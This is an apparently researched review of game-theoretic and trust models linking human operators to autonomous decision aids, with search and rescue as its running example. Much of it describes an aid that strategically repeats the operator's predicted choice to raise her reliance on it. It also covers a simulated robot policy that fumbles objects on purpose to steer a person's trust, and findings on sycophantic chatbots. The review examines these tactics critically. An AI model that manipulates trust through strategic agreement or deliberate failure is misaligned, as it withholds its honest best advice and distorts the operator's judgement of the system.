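# Game-theoretic models of a human operator and an autonomous decision aid in multi-agent task allocation

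## The operator, the aid and the elements of the game

Task allocation means deciding which member of a team, human or machine, does which task. When a person makes these decisions with the help of software, the result depends on both. A good recommendation helps little if the person ignores it, and whether they do depends partly on what the software recommended before. Researchers in robotics, control engineering and human factors have therefore used game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide.

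A mountain search coordinator might have three drones to look for a missing walker and a map that divides the hillside into sectors. A program would rank the sectors and recommend where to send each drone. The coordinator is the operator, and the program is the decision aid, or simply the aid. Rescue teams do not yet have quite this tool, but parts of it are starting to appear. The University of Glasgow's *Computer model that ‘thinks’ like a missing person* (2025) describes software that simulates lost people and draws a heat map of where they may be, and Seattle Mountain Rescue's *New Technology in Search and Rescue* mentions a program under development to help coordinate missions.

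### The parts of a game

A game has players, here the operator and the aid, and an order of moves. For example, the aid may recommend first and the operator then decide. Each player has partial information. The aid may have better terrain data, while the operator may have talked to the walker's family. Each player also has payoffs, numbers that rank the possible results, and these may differ between players. For example, an operator may have to write a report after every override, meaning every time she replaces or stops what the aid proposes. This gives her a reason to accept the aid's proposals that is not part of the aid's payoffs.

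In a game, a player's uncertainty comes from the other players, so the player has to work out how they will reason. Ordinary decision theory instead treats uncertainty as a move of nature, like the weather, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains.

Suppose the aid flies one drone itself while the operator flies another, and they choose sectors at the same moment. The operator's drone has a heat camera that works best on the wooded ridge. Both want to find the walker, and these invented figures give the chance of doing so within the hour:

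| | Aid picks the ridge | Aid picks the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Operator picks the ridge | 20% | 50% |
| Operator picks the valley | 30% | 20% |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, given what the other does. If the aid picks the valley, the operator's best response is the ridge. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. In symbols, no player $i$ can gain by switching from $\sigma_i^*$ to any other strategy $\sigma_i$ while the others keep theirs:

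$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*)$$

The table has two such equilibria, one worth 50% and one worth 30%. Both players do worse in the 30% equilibrium, but neither can improve on it alone, because if only one player switches, both drones end up in the same sector.

The order of moves can remove the problem. In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player moves first and anticipates the other's response. If the aid commits to the valley and the operator sees this, she picks the ridge and they get the 50%. An aid that recommends before the operator decides is often the leader, even though the operator makes the final decision.

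### A full game, or a plan against a modelled person

In a full game, the operator and the aid reason about each other. The operator considers what the aid is trying to achieve, and she changes her strategy if the aid changes its own. In many papers described as game-theoretic, only the aid optimises, while the operator follows a behavioural rule that is either fitted to data or assumed. *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance* (Heintzman and Williams, 2021) describes a two-player sequential game, but its operator also follows a behavioural rule and only its search-and-rescue aid optimises.

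Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, begins with the full game between a person and a robot and gives three decent reasons for the shortcut of not modeling the person as solving it. The computation is intractable. When the person and the robot have different payoffs, there will be many equilibria, so the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. People also do not make everyday decisions by solving games.

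Dragan's group tried several simpler models instead. In one, the person is a perfect collaborator with the same payoff as the robot, and the robot plans for both. People depart from such a plan almost at once, so the robot has to keep replanning. In an online experiment with 234 participants, teams finished shared routing puzzles faster with a replanning robot than with one that stuck to its first plan. In another model, the person is short-sighted and takes whatever action looks best now. The robot arranges its own actions so that this choice also turns out well later.

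A further model lets the person have a different payoff and compute a best response to the robot's plan $\mathbf{u}_R$, which they take as fixed. The robot then chooses the plan that does best once it has allowed for that response:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R(\mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(\mathbf{u}_R))$$

This has the structure of a leader-follower game with the robot as leader. The person optimises, but never tries to influence the robot.

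An operator model is the aid's mathematical description of how the operator will respond. In the simplest models, the operator follows a rule and does not optimise. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), for example, starts from a rule in which people accept a machine's prediction only when their own confidence falls below a threshold, and then makes acceptance probabilistic.

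This distinction affects what a result can establish. An aid might find from past data that operators accept recommendations marked "urgent", and so mark everything urgent. If the operator is modelled as a fixed rule fitted to that data, the tactic keeps working. A real coordinator would start ignoring the label within a night or two, and a full game would capture that because her strategy would respond to the aid's. A plan optimised against a model of a person depends on that model being accurate, and the aid's own behaviour may make it inaccurate. A useful test for any paper in this field is therefore whether its operator would act differently if she knew how the aid chooses.

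### Trust as a hidden quantity

Planning around a model of the operator is harder when the operator's behaviour depends on something the aid cannot observe. The usual tool is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards, observations, and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. Because part of the state is hidden, the planner keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation. It then picks the action with the highest expected total reward over time under that belief.

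Suppose the coordinator's trust is either high or low, and the aid initially assigns each a probability of 50%. Coordinators with high trust override 10% of recommendations, and those with low trust override 60%. After one override, the probability of low trust rises to about 86%. The aid might now offer an easy, checkable recommendation before a risky one. A myopic aid would not, because it recommends the best task each round and ignores the effect on later rounds.

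Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, built a planner of this kind for a table-clearing task with three water bottles, a fish can and a wine glass. The robot reaches for an object, and the person either lets it proceed or steps in. If the robot succeeds, the team earns 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If it drops the object, the team loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the score is zero. Letting the robot take the glass therefore scores higher on average than stepping in only if the robot succeeds more than 75% of the time. The threshold for the can is two thirds, and letting the robot take a bottle never scores lower than stepping in.

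The myopic robot went for the glass first, and people stopped it, whereas the trust-aware robot started with the bottles. In an online experiment with 201 participants, people working with the trust-aware robot intervened 31% less often on the glass and 54% less often on the can than with the myopic robot, and the team scored significantly higher. A laboratory version with 20 participants produced similar results. Even so, average trust did not differ significantly between the two robots. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes affect trust more than later ones, so a myopic robot that was allowed to move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust.

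The robot never failed in those trials, so winning trust could only help. The researchers then computed the best policy for a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. They allowed it to fail on purpose and cut the reward for bottles to 0.3. Under the resulting policy, the robot first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person let it proceed, it deliberately fumbled the bottles so that the person would step in when it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for a policy that maximised trust. The gap is small and comes from simulation, but it illustrates that the most trusted machine is not always the most useful. People might not tolerate deliberate fumbling, however.

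### Trust, reliance and the right to decide

The standard distinction between trust and reliance comes from Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable, and they treat reliance as a behaviour. A person's beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, which leads to an intention that the person acts on only if circumstances allow. Some papers openly treat trust and reliance as the same thing; *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* uses the words interchangeably.

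The coordinator trusts the aid if she expects its ranking to help find the walker even though she cannot check the ranking. She relies on the aid when she sends the drone where it recommends. She may do either without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system but have no time to engage it, and a coordinator who doubts the ranking may still follow it because she has nothing better.

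Calibrated reliance means following the aid when it is likely to do better than the operator, and not otherwise. For example, the coordinator accepts the aid's advice on open moorland but uses her own judgement about an old quarry that is missing from its map. Deference means letting the other side's judgement settle a choice. The coordinator defers if she favours the ridge but sends the drone to the valley because the aid recommends it. If they had agreed on the valley from the start, she would not have been deferring. The aid can also defer, for instance by dropping its own ranking and planning the other two drones around her choice.

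Final authority is the right to make the choice that is carried out, whatever the other side recommends. A coordinator who accepts every recommendation still has final authority, because she could have sent the drones elsewhere. Whether a person should have this authority is a separate question. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), the largest group of studies (18, or 34%) has one machine advising one person who alone makes the final decision.

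### What too much and too little reliance cost

Lee and See borrow two terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Their example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and ran aground because the crew did not intervene. For disuse, they cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

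Suppose someone must judge whether each of 100 sectors should get a drone now, and that 80 of the sectors are routine and 20 are unusual. The coordinator is right 70% of the time on both kinds. The aid is right 90% of the time on routine sectors and 50% of the time on unusual ones.

| What the coordinator does | Right on 80 routine | Right on 20 unusual | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses her own judgement everywhere | 56 | 14 | 70 |
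| Follows the aid everywhere | 72 | 10 | 82 |
| Follows the aid on routine sectors only | 72 | 14 | 86 |
| Follows the aid on unusual sectors only | 56 | 10 | 66 |

Over-reliance, following the aid on the unusual sectors too, loses 4 correct judgements, while under-reliance, ignoring it on the routine ones, loses 16. If half the sectors were unusual, either player alone would get 70 right and calibrated reliance would get 80, so each error would lose 10. The relative size of the two losses therefore depends heavily on the share of unusual sectors. Under-reliance may be more common in practice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found it was, though with large differences between settings.

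This assumes that the coordinator can tell an unusual sector from a routine one. If she can't, her best choice is to follow the aid everywhere, which gives 82. Lee and See distinguish three properties of trust in automation. Calibration is how well trust matches what the automation can do, resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability, and specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the machine as a whole. A coordinator who thinks the aid is right 82% of the time is correct on average, but she can't reach 86 without knowing which sectors are unusual.

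Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) make the same idea precise in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure reliance as the probability that the person goes with the machine's recommendation when the two recommendations differ, because when they agree, one can't tell whom the person followed. Their baseline is the better of the two working alone (82 here), and their benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees the available information and picks whom to follow case by case (86, if the type of sector is the only information available). They split any shortfall from that benchmark into reliance loss, from following the machine too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases. A coordinator who follows the aid on 80 sectors picked at random gets about 80 right. Because she follows it about as often as she should, most of her loss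 is discrimination loss.

The more common definition counts reliance as appropriate when the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Guo and colleagues object that this confuses a bad decision with bad luck. The example supports their objection, because a perfectly calibrated coordinator still accepts 8 wrong recommendations on routine sectors, and the common definition would count each one as over-reliance. Researchers have not yet settled on a measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged the final decision against the correctness of the advice, ten also took into account whether the person's first answer was right, and two measured whether the machine's influence helped or harmed. Twenty of the 22 used novices, so their results may not apply to trained operators.

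### Where the field comes from

The operator in these models comes from supervisory control, the study of people who set tasks for a machine and step in when necessary. Lee and See trace the interest in trust to Sheridan, who argued in 1975 that trust might shape relations between people and automation much as it does between people. Muir, and then Lee and Moray, studied the idea in the laboratory in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Game theory reached autonomous vehicles through military research. In the 1950s Rufus Isaacs worked out how a missile should chase an aircraft that is evading it as well as possible. He assumed that the players had opposed goals and knew each other's capabilities perfectly, assumptions that fit an operator and an aid poorly.

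*Game Theory for Human–Machine Teaming*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, attributes current interest in the subject to armies wanting machines to move from closely supervised tools to teammates. These teammates would form their own estimates and choose their own courses of action, while people would keep command. The article argues that most AI methods come from settings with a single decision-maker and treat whatever the machine did not cause as chance. It calls this the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who believed he was alone. A decision aid makes this mistake if it treats an operator's overrides as random noise.

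As a remedy, the article proposes that each machine estimate what the others know, what they think it knows, and so on, and then solve the resulting game. In theory these estimates never end, although the article cites recent studies suggesting that the later ones matter less and less. Dragan's objection that people do not decide by solving games still applies, and the article partly concedes it by allowing that for humans the procedure may serve only as an abstraction. It also calls the available frameworks relatively immature and recommends that the army try them first on narrow, repeatable tasks.

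## A search-and-rescue aid that sometimes repeats the operator's choice

Heintzman and Williams, two engineers at Virginia Tech, studied a narrow, repeatable task of this kind. An operator searching for a lost person assigns tasks one at a time to a drone or a human searcher, and an aid suggests tasks to her. Unusually, when the aid predicts that she will ignore its advice, it suggests the task it predicts she has already picked, even if it rates another task higher, because people may come to rely more on an aid that agrees with them.

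### One round of the game

Each round has four moves:

1. The operator picks a task, $h_i$, without any input from the aid.
2. The aid suggests a task, $a_i$, which may or may not be the same one.
3. The operator keeps her pick or switches to the suggestion. The result is the final task, $h_i^*$.
4. The drone or searcher carries out the final task, and the team receives a reward, $R_E(h_i^*, V_i)$.

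The index $i$ numbers the rounds. $V_i$ is a list of numbers that describes the state of the search, such as how likely the walker is to be in each sector. The reward depends partly on chance and stands for something like the information gained from searching a sector. The aid's goal is to choose the suggestions that make the total reward over $K$ rounds as large as possible:

$$\max_{a_1, \dots, a_K} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} R_E(h_i^*, V_i)$$

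The operator has final authority, so the aid can affect the total only through its suggestions. It bases them on a prediction of her pick, $\hat{h}_i$, so a suggestion meant to match her pick may differ from it.

### From belief to reliance

The operator model comes from *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006). In decision field theory, a person weighing two options shifts attention between the possible outcomes, and each shift moves her preference towards one option. She decides when the preference crosses a threshold. Gao and Lee extended the theory from a single decision to a long series of decisions between automatic and manual control. In their model, the operator's trust slowly follows her belief about the machine's capability, and her self-confidence slowly follows her belief about her own capability. Her preference for automation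 is her trust minus her self-confidence.

Heintzman and Williams drop self-confidence and keep the belief about the machine. They then add a term of their own for agreement:

$$B(n) = B(n-1) + b_1\,[C(n-1) - B(n-1)] + A\,b_2\,[1 - B(n-1)]$$

Here $B(n)$ is the operator's belief in the aid's capability at step $n$, and $C$ is the true capability. The weights $b_1$ and $b_2$ are both between 0 and 1. The weight $b_1$ describes how clearly the interface shows the aid's capability, so the $b_1$ term moves belief towards $C$. The variable $A$ is $+1$ if the aid's suggestion matches the operator's own pick and $-1$ if it does not, and $b_2$ sets how much this affects her belief. Agreement moves belief towards 1 regardless of $C$, and disagreement moves it away from 1.

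Belief then feeds into preference:

$$P(n) = (1-s)\,P(n-1) + s\,B(n) + \varepsilon(n)$$

$P(n)$ is the preference for relying on the aid, $s$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is random noise with mean zero. The operator takes the aid's suggestion ($d = 1$) if $P(n)$ is at or above a threshold $\theta$, and otherwise keeps her own pick ($d = 0$). In the equation, a larger $s$ gives more weight to the new belief, so it means less inertia, which is also how Gao and Lee describe it. Heintzman and Williams, however, call $s$ inertia and write as if a larger $s$ made the operator slower to change.

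Suppose the operator's belief is 0.50 and the true capability is 0.70. Let both weights be 0.03, the middle of the range in the paper's simulations. If the aid agrees with her pick, her belief becomes

$$0.50 + 0.03(0.70 - 0.50) + 0.03(1 - 0.50) = 0.521$$

If the aid disagrees, the last term changes sign and her belief falls to 0.491, even though she was already underestimating the aid and the interface showed a higher capability than she believed it had. In this example, agreement has two and a half times the effect of the capability information.

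Gao and Lee tested a similar model against 24 people who ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant and could switch between automatic and manual control as faults appeared and grew. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the four conditions, although they chose some parameters by searching for a good fit.

That is decent support for the original model, but weaker support for the simplified version. Gao and Lee's operator switches to automation when her preference rises above $+\theta$, switches back to manual control when it falls below $-\theta$, and otherwise keeps doing what she is doing. When they set $\theta$ to zero, which leaves a single switching point as in Heintzman and Williams's model, the fit fell to 6%. Picking a task once per round differs from running a plant continuously, so the fit may not fall in the same way there, but nobody has checked.

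The model also leaves out self-confidence, which probably matters. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 206 trials from 27 people in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to adopt the machine's (odds ratio 0.58). A coordinator who is sure about the ridge will be less willing to accept a suggestion of the valley, however capable she thinks the aid is. Because the model's threshold is fixed, it cannot represent a coordinator who resists the aid on this choice but is open to its suggestions on others.

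### When the aid repeats and when it recommends

The aid cannot observe the operator's preference, so it runs its own copy of her equations with estimated parameters. Heintzman and Williams call this copy the indicator model. It predicts whether she will rely on the aid this round. If it predicts that she will, the aid suggests the best task, $a_{\text{opt}}$. Otherwise, the aid suggests $\hat{h}_i$, the task it predicts she has picked.

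If the operator will keep her own pick regardless, a better suggestion cannot improve this round, and she will count it as a disagreement. Repeating her pick does not worsen this round's result and raises her belief in the aid, so she may be willing to follow it in a later round when it has a better choice to suggest.

This works as long as the aid forecasts her reliance correctly. There are four combinations:

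| The aid expects | The operator | Result for the task | Result for her belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Relies | She gets the best task | Falls if she had picked another task |
| Reliance | Keeps her pick | She refuses the best task, unless it was already her pick | Falls if the two differ, where repeating her pick would have raised it |
| No reliance | Relies | She gets the task the aid predicted she had picked, even if a better one exists | Rises if the prediction was right |
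| No reliance | Keeps her pick | She does what she would have done without the aid | Rises if the prediction was right and falls if it was wrong |

Wrongly expecting the coordinator to rely on the aid is the less harmful mistake. The team does no worse in that round than if the aid had repeated her pick, and the loss is the difference between a belief of 0.521 and one of 0.491. Wrongly expecting her to refuse can make the team fail the task, because the aid repeats her own choice when she would have followed good advice. The result is worse if the aid also mispredicts her pick. For example, if she correctly chose the valley but the aid guesses that she chose the ridge, it suggests the ridge and she switches to the wrong answer.

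The rule does not account for this asymmetry. Chen and colleagues' table-clearing robot kept a probability for each level of trust and planned several steps ahead, whereas this aid acts on a yes-or-no forecast and does not compare the rewards at stake. Suppose the aid estimates a 60% chance that the coordinator will ignore it, and the best sector is far better than the one she probably picked. Recommending the best sector would be sensible, since she might accept it, but the rule makes the aid repeat her probable pick.

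### Calibrating reliance or only raising it

Heintzman and Williams describe their aid as calibrating the operator's reliance. Their own belief equation gives some reason to doubt this. They do not work out where belief ends up if the aid agrees with the operator in every round, but the answer follows in one step. Belief stops moving when the two pulls in the equation add up to zero:

$$b_1(C - B^*) + b_2(1 - B^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad B^* = \frac{b_1 C + b_2}{b_1 + b_2}$$

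With a true capability of 0.70 and both weights at 0.03, $B^*$ is 0.85, so the operator ends up overestimating the aid by 0.15. If her threshold is 0.80, she will rely on the aid, though she would not if she knew its true capability. Starting from 0.50, her belief passes the true value after 14 agreements in a row.

The overestimate grows as $b_1$ shrinks. If $b_1$ is zero, she learns nothing about the aid's capability, and constant agreement takes her belief to 1 however poor the aid is. The paper considers only operators who can always see the capability, for instance through an interface. This assumption may be optimistic for a search, where an empty sector does not prove that the advice was bad and the right answer may not be known for days. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people adjusted their reliance to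 an advisor's quality only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right.

Heintzman and Williams say that a designer should not give the operator an inflated capability figure, because that would undermine the goal of appropriate reliance. Inflating her belief by repeating her choices does not seem much better, since she ends up with the same mistaken belief even though the display is accurate.

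In fairness, an aid that always gives its honest best suggestion does not produce calibrated belief in this model either. Suppose its suggestions match her picks in a share $q$ of rounds, at random. The average of $A$ is then $2q - 1$, and her average belief settles at

$$B^* = \frac{b_1 C + (2q-1)\,b_2}{b_1 + (2q-1)\,b_2}$$

provided that the denominator is positive. With the same numbers as before, belief is correct only if the two agree exactly half the time. At 80% agreement it settles at 0.81, and at 40% agreement it settles at about 0.63. So an operator who usually finds the best task herself will overrate an honest aid, and one who usually misses it will underrate the aid, although she has the most to gain from it. For her, some repetition would correct a real error.

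The aid stops repeating the operator's choices once it expects her to rely on it. This stopping point depends on her threshold for relying on the aid, not on the aid's true capability. If her threshold is higher than the true capability, the aid will keep repeating her choices until she overestimates its capability. This aid has no interest of its own in being used, but the same rule would be more worrying in an aid whose vendor earns money from every use.

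The aid could instead say nothing. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) models the same order of moves, except that the aid may withhold its advice, which the model treats as recommending the person's own choice. Heintzman and Williams's aid must always suggest something. If an operator took silence as neither agreement nor disagreement, $A$ would be 0 and her belief in the worked example would rise from 0.50 to 0.506. In the long run it would settle at the true 0.70. An aid that stayed silent whenever it predicted a refusal would therefore avoid the penalty for disagreeing without endorsing a choice it rates as poor. Her belief would rise more slowly, taking 23 silent rounds to reach 0.60, compared with 6 rounds of agreement. She might also well read silence as approval, which would remove the advantage.

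Repetition also makes agreement less informative, a drawback that the equations leave out. Suppose there are two sectors, the coordinator is right 60% of the time, and an honest aid is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they agree, her pick is right about 86% of the time, and she can reasonably send a second drone to the same sector. If the aid instead repeats her pick in half of all rounds, chosen at random, her pick is right only about 69% of the time when they agree. If the aid always repeats her pick, agreement adds no information, and her pick is right 60% of the time.

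A coordinator who understood this would stop being impressed by agreement. The operator in the model cannot do so, because $b_2$ is fixed.

Heintzman and Williams accept that matching the operator's pick is not always right, since an aid might need to lower her reliance if she were using it unsafely. They say their formulation allows for this, but they leave it to future work because their data are limited and the idea needs tests with people. In the belief equation, an aid can lower her trust only by disagreeing with her, and an aid that disagreed just for this purpose would soon be giving deliberately wrong advice. Showing her more clearly where the aid is weak seems better. The need to lower reliance is plausible. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that people with high trust in an assistant accept more of its incorrect recommendations, while those with low trust reject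 more of its correct ones.

### The simulated test

Heintzman and Williams tested the aid on data from the 2018 Choice Prediction Competition (CPC18), in which research teams competed to predict how people choose between gambles. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the data, which contain 694,500 choices made by 926 people across 270 pairs of gambles. Each person faced 30 pairs and chose 25 times within each. They got no feedback on the first five choices in a pair, and after each later choice they saw what both gambles had paid.

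In one example from Heintzman and Williams, gamble A offers a 25% chance of 3 points and gamble B a 20% chance of 4. They use the gambles to stand in for search tasks. A risky gamble might represent a quick sweep over a large area, and a safe one a slow, methodical search. The analogy is loose, because the people in the data were not searching for anyone and had no expertise to bring to the choice. Heintzman and Williams say the participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. But Plonsky and colleagues, who ran the competition, say the 480 people in its two new experiments, most of them undergraduates, took part at the Technion and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *How Many Mechanisms?* (2026), which reuses the data, also gives Israel as the place of recruitment.

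The aid predicts the operator's choice with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network suited to sequences. Its inputs are a person's last five choices and a description of the two gambles. It correctly predicted about 80% to 83% of the choices held back from training. Random guessing between two options would be right half the time. Heintzman and Williams do not compare the network with a simple rule, such as predicting that a person will repeat their last choice. Predicting which of forty map sectors a coordinator will choose would be harder.

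The aid also has to learn each operator's parameters. It starts with distorted versions of the true values and corrects them by approximate Bayesian computation, which simulates many operators with different parameters and keeps those whose behaviour resembles what the aid has observed. The aid makes a correction every 250 trials, but a new simulated operator arrives after 750, so it can use only two corrections per operator. Most of the improvement comes from the first. A real coordinator would be unlikely to assign the 250 tasks needed for even one correction in a single search.

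No participant saw the aid, so all reliance on it in the test was simulated. The operator's first picks came from recorded choices, and the equations above, with randomly drawn parameters, determined whether she then took the suggestion. Because the choices were already recorded, the advice could not change the person's next pick. The aid's model of the operator used the same equations as the simulated operator, so the aid only had to estimate the parameters, but those equations might be wrong for a real person.

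The comparison was with a myopic aid, which suggests the best task in every round. (The paper's abstract describes this aid as one that only suggests predicted human actions, but the simulations use the best task.) Heintzman and Williams tried nine combinations of $s$ and $b_2$ at each of three thresholds. The table gives the percentage by which mean reliance was higher with their aid, with averages calculated from their figures:

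| Operator's threshold $\theta$ | Smallest gain | Largest gain | Average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 7.8% | 5.9% |
| 0.6 | 7.0% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| 0.7 | 8.0% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

They regard gains of 5% or less as negligible, and three of the 27 combinations fall in that range. The gains are mostly larger for operators with high thresholds. That makes sense, because these operators refuse most often and so give the aid the most opportunities to agree with them.

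The aid's stated goal is task reward, but the table shows reliance, and reward may not have risen with it. A simulated operator counts as relying whenever her preference is above the threshold, even if the aid has just repeated her own choice and nothing changes. Guo and colleagues' measure would exclude those rounds because it counts only cases where the two recommendations differ.

Misjudged rounds could also cancel the gain. Suppose an operator relies on the myopic aid in 50 rounds out of 100 and on the new aid in 55, a gain of 10%. The myopic aid offers the best task in all 50. If the new aid wrongly predicts a refusal in a tenth of its 55 rounds, it is certain to offer the best task in only 49 or 50, which removes its advantage. The real error rate may be lower, but without reward figures it is impossible to tell which aid did better.

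The test also could not have revealed over-reliance. The aid has the odds of both gambles and calculates which is more likely to pay more over the remaining trials. By that measure, its best task is never worse than the operator's pick, so more reliance on its real advice is always better. In a real search, a coordinator who knows about a quarry missing from the aid's map might choose better than the aid. To show calibration, Heintzman and Williams would have needed an aid that is sometimes worse than the operator, and evidence that operators relied on it less in those cases.

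### Whether agreement earns reliance

The scheme depends on the agreement term, which assumes that people rely more on an assistant that agrees with them. Most of the recent evidence on this comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users or flatter them too much. The findings apply only partly to this aid, because chatbots give reasons and compliments while the aid only names a task.

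The basic effect has reasonable support. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that people more readily trust and accept advice that fits their prior beliefs, and often discount advice that is far from their first judgement. It also cites a counterexample in which clinicians moved towards an algorithm's estimates even when they strongly disagreed with them at first.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people on personal conflicts, some hypothetical and some from the participants' own lives. Participants rated a sycophantic assistant's responses about 9% higher in quality than those of a less agreeable one, and they trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. They also became more convinced that they were in the right, in situations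 where most outsiders thought they were not.

These were single encounters, but the aid needs an effect that builds up over many rounds. It is also hard to tell whether agreement raised trust or disagreement lowered it, because the less agreeable assistant in the hypothetical conflicts sided with the outsiders who thought the person was wrong. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an agreeing AI with a neutral one because affirming people and challenging them may have separate effects. Heintzman and Williams's equation uses the same weight, $b_2$, for agreement and disagreement.

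Tone also affects whether agreement builds trust. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either adapted to their opinion or kept a balanced position, in either a neutral or a complimentary tone. Adapting raised trust when the chatbot was neutral but lowered it when the chatbot was complimentary, apparently because the combination seemed fake. This result is encouraging for Heintzman and Williams's aid, which agrees without praise, but Sun and Wang warn that quiet agreement could lead people to trust a system beyond its abilities.

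The equation goes wrong, I would think, at higher doses of agreement.

In the equation, agreement always raises belief, but by less as belief nears 1. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people state their leaning on a decision, chat with an AI and then decide. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning. A more sycophantic version increased the difference to 59 points. People found that version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) also found that making an already agreeable assistant more sycophantic did not significantly improve its ratings.

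Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is less favourable to the aid. Despite the flattery, chatting with the standard AI moved people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. The explanation they favour is that people expect some flattery, discount it and use the remaining information, as an operator would in a full game. People who used AI at least weekly also moved further from their first leaning than others did, which is consistent with users learning to discount flattery. If coordinators learn in the same way, $b_2$ will shrink with experience, and the aid's method will become less effective with the people who use it most.

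Some people may not want an advisor to agree with their decision. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, offered 121 people three AI advisors on everyday moral dilemmas. People most often (40% of the time) chose to ask the advisor that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision, about 8 percentage points more often than the advisor that matched them on both. When they considered using the advisors for new tasks, such as drafting a message or acting for them, their preference shifted 12.9 points towards the advisor that matched on both. So agreement on the decision may matter less when people ask for advice, as the search coordinator does while keeping final authority, than when they hand over a task.

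Modest, plain agreement is fairly likely to raise trust for a while. Heintzman and Williams need a more specific effect, which is that an operator the aid has agreed with will later follow it when it contradicts her. These experiments mostly measured ratings, stated trust and willingness to return, which don't directly show this.

### Choosing before seeing the advice

The aid can agree with the operator only because she picks a task first. This order is common in experiments. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as a classic framework called the judge-advisor system, in which a person makes a first prediction, sees the advice and then makes a final decision. The order lets researchers measure reliance by comparing the two answers. But it might change the final answer, since someone who has committed to the ridge may be reluctant to give it up.

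*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) says that the effect of the order in which the person and the machine choose is not entirely clear. It cites a large study by Green and Chen in which their joint performance improved when the person chose first.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing doctors an AI's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy doctors worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model now several generations old. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and those who answered first scored 82%, against 75% without AI. The 3-point difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and the next steps, the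 decisions that matter most in practice, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better.

The other doctors, who committed first, still revised their decisions after seeing the AI's response, and their scores on those decisions rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Even so, the result suggests that choosing first may make people do slightly worse when the machine is better than they are, as it was here, because they are reluctant to change their answers. The same reluctance would protect them if the machine were weaker.

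The order also affected the AI, even though it had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its own list of diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases when it had seen them beforehand, and in only 3% when it had not. A language model that sees the coordinator's pick may therefore repeat it even without a rule to do so, including in rounds where she would have followed a better suggestion. Heintzman and Williams's aid avoids this because it works out the best task separately from its prediction of her pick. Anyone building a similar aid on a language model would do well to have it rank the sectors before it sees her choice.

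## A robot that acts to change what its partner believes

Heintzman and Williams's aid sometimes does not recommend the best task now so that the operator may listen to it later. A robot can make a similar sacrifice by failing on purpose to show its human partner what it cannot do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017) worked out when such a failure is worthwhile in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*.

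### The table-clearing game

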